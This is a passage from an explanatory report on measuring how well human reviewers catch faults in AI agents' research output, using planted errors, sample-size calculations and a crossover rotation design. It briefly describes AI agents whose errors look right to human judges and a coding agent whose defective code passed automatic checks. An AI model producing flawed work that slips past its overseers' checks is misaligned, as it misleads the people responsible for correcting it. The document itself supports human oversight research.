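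Other employers already do this. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center disguises test samples as ordinary casework in six of its sections, including toxicology and firearms. The disguise is important because analysts may behave differently when they know they are taking a test, as *Blind testing in firearms* notes. Many airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags, partly to identify security officers who miss too many. But the images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the test less useful, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

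Planting realistic errors in research is harder than it sounds. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and sent them to AI reviewing systems. His first set was so basic that the systems found nearly all of them, so he made the errors harder, mainly by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. Individual systems then caught between 30 and 71 of the 100. Together they caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. He did not check every planted error by hand, so a few may be invalid.

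A laboratory should therefore run its AI reviewing tools on each altered report first, because catching a fault that the tools reliably flag is little evidence of what the human reviewer adds. It should also plant omissions as well as mistakes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* provides good patterns, such as a missing control or a handful of failures presented as proof that nothing works. Another method is to deliberately break the field's reporting guidelines, as *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* did to put ten errors in each of five medical papers.

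Some reports should contain no planted fault, because otherwise a reviewer could catch every fault by rejecting everything. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, using one clean copy of each paper and three copies with errors graded as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error was a figure in the abstract that differed from the body of the paper in the second decimal place, and a blatant one was a set of percentages that added up to more than 100. Grading planted faults is useful for a rotation too, because reviewers may still spot blatant faults long after they start to miss subtle ones.

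Planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be the kind that look right to human judges, and a fault that a colleague inserts has not been selected for looking right. The laboratory should therefore keep a file of real faults that were found only after approval, and model planted faults on them whenever it can.

The main danger of planting faults in reports is that somebody acts on an altered one. The person who plants the faults should keep a list of them, work only on copies that agents and other projects cannot read, and intercept each verdict before it reaches anyone else. Staff should know that the laboratory plants faults but not where. A low score should lead to more hands-on time rather than a worse performance review. Otherwise, people will spend their effort guessing which reports are tests.

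### How many faults people catch

Human reviewers missed most of the errors in one such test. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers, each with nine major errors added, to 607 people who reviewed for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Short training courses made only a slight difference.

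That figure may understate the reviewers' ability. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from another such experiment at the journal recalled telling the editors that the paper was beyond repair, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more. His error count would have been low even though his judgement was sound. A laboratory can avoid this problem by planting one serious fault in each report and recording whether the reviewer finds it.

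The closest test to the work of an alignment reviewer is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent produced code that passed the automatic checks but contained a defect. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while experience of using AI agents made no significant difference. This modestly supports the idea that good checking depends on knowing how to do the work, although the study included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

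Several of their other results bear on how to run a test:

- Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they failed to fix the defect. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore no substitute for planting faults.
- The share fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Reviewers who have just run experiments and those who have not must therefore see faults of equal difficulty.
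- The share rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Reviewers should not learn their scores until the test is over.
- People fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to space planted faults irregularly.

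### How many reviews the test needs

Suppose reviewers who have not run experiments recently catch 60% of the planted faults and the laboratory wants to know whether a hands-on period raises this to 75%. The usual formula for the number of reviews in each group is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75 and p̄ is their average, 0.675. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The formula gives 152 reviews in each group. If the starting rate were 30%, as at the *BMJ*, a rise of 15 points would take 163, so a wrong guess about the starting rate changes the number of reviews needed only slightly. A smaller rise takes many more reviews to detect. Going from 65% to 75% would take 329 in each group.

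These figures are calculated as if every review were independent, but some people are better reviewers than others, so ten reviews by one person carry less information than one review by each of ten people. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, explain how to allow for this in medical trials. For two results from the same hospital, they use one correlation, ρ, if the results come from the same period and another, η, if they come from different periods. In a laboratory, each reviewer takes the place of a hospital.

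If each person does m reviews in only one condition, the number of reviews must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each person does m reviews in each of the two conditions, the multiplier falls to 1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη, because comparing people with themselves removes the lasting differences between them. If m is 13, ρ is 0.10 and η is 0.08, the multipliers are 2.2 and 1.16. After Arnup and colleagues' correction for small numbers, the first design needs 54 reviewers and the second needs 16, which is the whole team above.

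The values of ρ and η in this example are assumptions, and the answer is sensitive to them. The example sets η at 0.8 of ρ, following one suggestion that Arnup and colleagues report. Another suggestion is to use half, in which case the test would need 21 reviewers. Arnup and colleagues also cite a review in which only 10% of such trials had a properly calculated sample size. A laboratory should estimate both correlations from its first few months of results and extend the test if necessary.

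### A crossover inside the calendar

Testing each person in both conditions is called a crossover design. The staggered calendar already contains one. For a pair from groups A and C it looks like this:

| Months | Person drawn to go first | Her partner |
|---|---|---|
| Jan–Feb | Runs experiments | Reviews |
| Mar–Apr | Reviews, with 13 planted faults | Reviews, with 13 planted faults |
| May–Jun | Reviews | Runs experiments |
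| Jul–Aug | Reviews, with 13 planted faults | Reviews, with 13 planted faults |

Pairs from groups B and D do the same two months later. Half the people run experiments before the first test and half before the second, so any general improvement with practice, or any change in the agents, affects both conditions equally.

The whole test takes 416 reviews, but the laboratory only needs to prepare 52 altered reports if it gives each to eight people, four who have just run experiments and four who have not. Both groups then review the same reports, which also solves the problem of unequal difficulty. If a review takes four hours, the 13 in each test period take a reviewer about six and a half working days out of two months. Clean reports add to this time, so they should be real work that two other people have already checked.

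The weakness of any crossover is that the effect of the first period can last into the second. Here it almost certainly will, because the rotation is meant to have a lasting effect. By July the person who went first has been back in review for four months, and with a D of 12 months she still has most of the skill she regained. The second comparison will therefore show a smaller difference than the first. In the model, a reviewer who finished a hands-on period four to six months ago has about 87% of the skill of one who has just returned. If the one who has just returned catches 75% of faults, the other catches about 65%, and a single round with 16 people would often miss a difference of that size.

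Reporting the two halves separately and continuing through several cycles is more practical than waiting a year or more between them. Waiting would reduce the overlap, but the agents would have changed by then. The overlap makes rotation look less useful than it is, so a clear benefit is believable, but finding no difference after one round is weak evidence that rotation doesn't help. If the effect lasts so long that the results of the two halves never diverge, the team can also use much longer oversight periods.

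The laboratory should write down in advance which result it will treat as decisive and how it will analyse the data. The checklist in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* includes an item for stating where others can find the full protocol and analysis plan. The laboratory could also give reviewers who are waiting their turn half a day of experiments a week, to test whether a full hands-on period is better than regular practice, which is less demanding to arrange.

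### How a rotation fails

A schedule can look healthy on paper long after it has stopped working. There is little research on how this happens in a laboratory, so the thresholds in this table are judgement calls:

| Failure | Early sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies cancel hands-on periods | More than a quarter of planned days lost in six months, or the same person postponed twice | Rebook within eight weeks, and require a named manager to approve each cancellation |
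| Hands-on periods fill with token projects | The researcher diagnosed no failure herself and cannot explain the design without an agent | Change the project, and have a colleague approve the next one in advance |
| Reviewers return to unfamiliar systems | Fewer planted faults caught in the first two weeks back than before leaving | Add overlap days and a briefing on what changed |
| Queues grow | Waiting time rises for three months in a row, or reviews get shorter | Send less work for review, add reviewers or shorten hands-on periods |

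If one hands-on period is cancelled, a reviewer on the six-month schedule goes 14 months without running experiments, and in the model her low point falls from 0.79 to 0.65. The best reviewers are the most likely to be called back, so the laboratory should look at each person's record, because a team average can hide the problem.

A token project is harder to detect, because the timesheet and the final report both look normal. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a check that would work here in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. An auditor picks a piece of research and, at short notice, asks the people responsible to explain its design, results and failures. The meeting lasts up to 90 minutes, and they may not get answers from an AI. Nobody has tried this at a leading laboratory.

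Such a check need not cover every project. A team of 16 on the six-month schedule completes about 24 hands-on projects a year. If a quarter are token efforts, examining nine at random gives a better than 90% chance of finding at least one, by Bodkin and colleagues' calculation. If only one in 20 is a token effort, the same chance requires examining 45, so random checks work well only once the problem has become common. Someone who knows the team should therefore choose some of the projects to check because they suspect those are token efforts.

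A researcher may spend half her hands-on period learning new software, or return to review and find that the agents she knew have been replaced. If the agents have changed, her catch rate could fall just after the rotation was supposed to raise it. A laboratory that looked only at her first two weeks back would conclude that running experiments had made her worse at reviewing, so it should report those weeks separately.

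A growing queue is the most visible failure and the easiest to blame on the wrong cause. If 12 reviewers can each handle five reports a week and agents produce 60, losing one reviewer adds five reports to the queue every week, or 40 over an eight-week absence. The queue also grows when agents get faster, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automated researchers can generate more experiments, code and decisions for people to review in the same time. The laboratory should plot the number of new reports next to the number of reviewers at work to see which has changed.

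When queues grow, reviewers may hurry before anyone notices a delay. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in more than 2,000 open-source AI projects and compared how many comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate for AI-assisted code was 36% of the overall rate in early 2024, before coding agents were common. For code with no detectable AI use, it was 46%. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code or longer files, and the researchers treat the measure as a reason to look closer, not as proof of poor understanding. A laboratory can look closer by planting more faults where comments have become rare.

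### When to shorten, lengthen or stop

After two or three cycles, the laboratory can compare each reviewer's catch rate in her first two months back on oversight with her rate in the last two months before she leaves again. If the later rate is lower by ten points or more, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, oversight periods are too long and the laboratory should shorten them, starting with the people who approve releases. If the interval excludes a fall of ten points, the laboratory can lengthen the periods and have fewer changeovers. If the interval includes both zero and a ten-point fall, it should keep the schedule and continue testing.

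The length of the hands-on period needs its own check. If reviewers who finish their project early return with the same catch rate as those who need the full eight weeks, the period can probably be shorter. But people who finish early may simply be better, so the laboratory should confirm the result by randomly assigning some reviewers to six-week periods.

Whether to stop rotating staff depends on what they would do instead. For example, 16 people might catch 60% of faults if they never rotated and 75% if they did, ignoring changeovers. If agents produce more reports than anyone can read, 16 permanent reviewers find more faults in total than a rotation with 12 people reviewing at a time, because 16 × 0.60 is 9.6 and 12 × 0.75 is 9.0. The rotated reviewers would have to catch 80% to match the permanent ones.

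If 12 people can read everything, rotation gives the better result. The four extra permanent reviewers could give only a third of the reports a second reading. Two independent readers who each catch 60% of faults together catch 84%, so the overall rate would rise to 68%, still below the 75% with rotation. It would be lower than 68% if both readers tended to miss the same faults. A laboratory should therefore suspend its rotation while important reports are going unread, but it should first ask whether it can slow the agents down instead.

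The laboratory should end the rotation if reviewers fresh from experiments do no better than the others over several cycles, with enough reviews to rule out a difference large enough to justify rotating. Keeping a permanent core of reviewers makes this decision safer, because the laboratory can also see how well people review after years without running experiments. Core reviewers may differ from those who rotate, so their results are weaker evidence than the crossover. But if they continue to find the hardest planted faults as often as everyone else, reviewing skill stays high without experimental work, and the time spent on experiments would be better spent on review.
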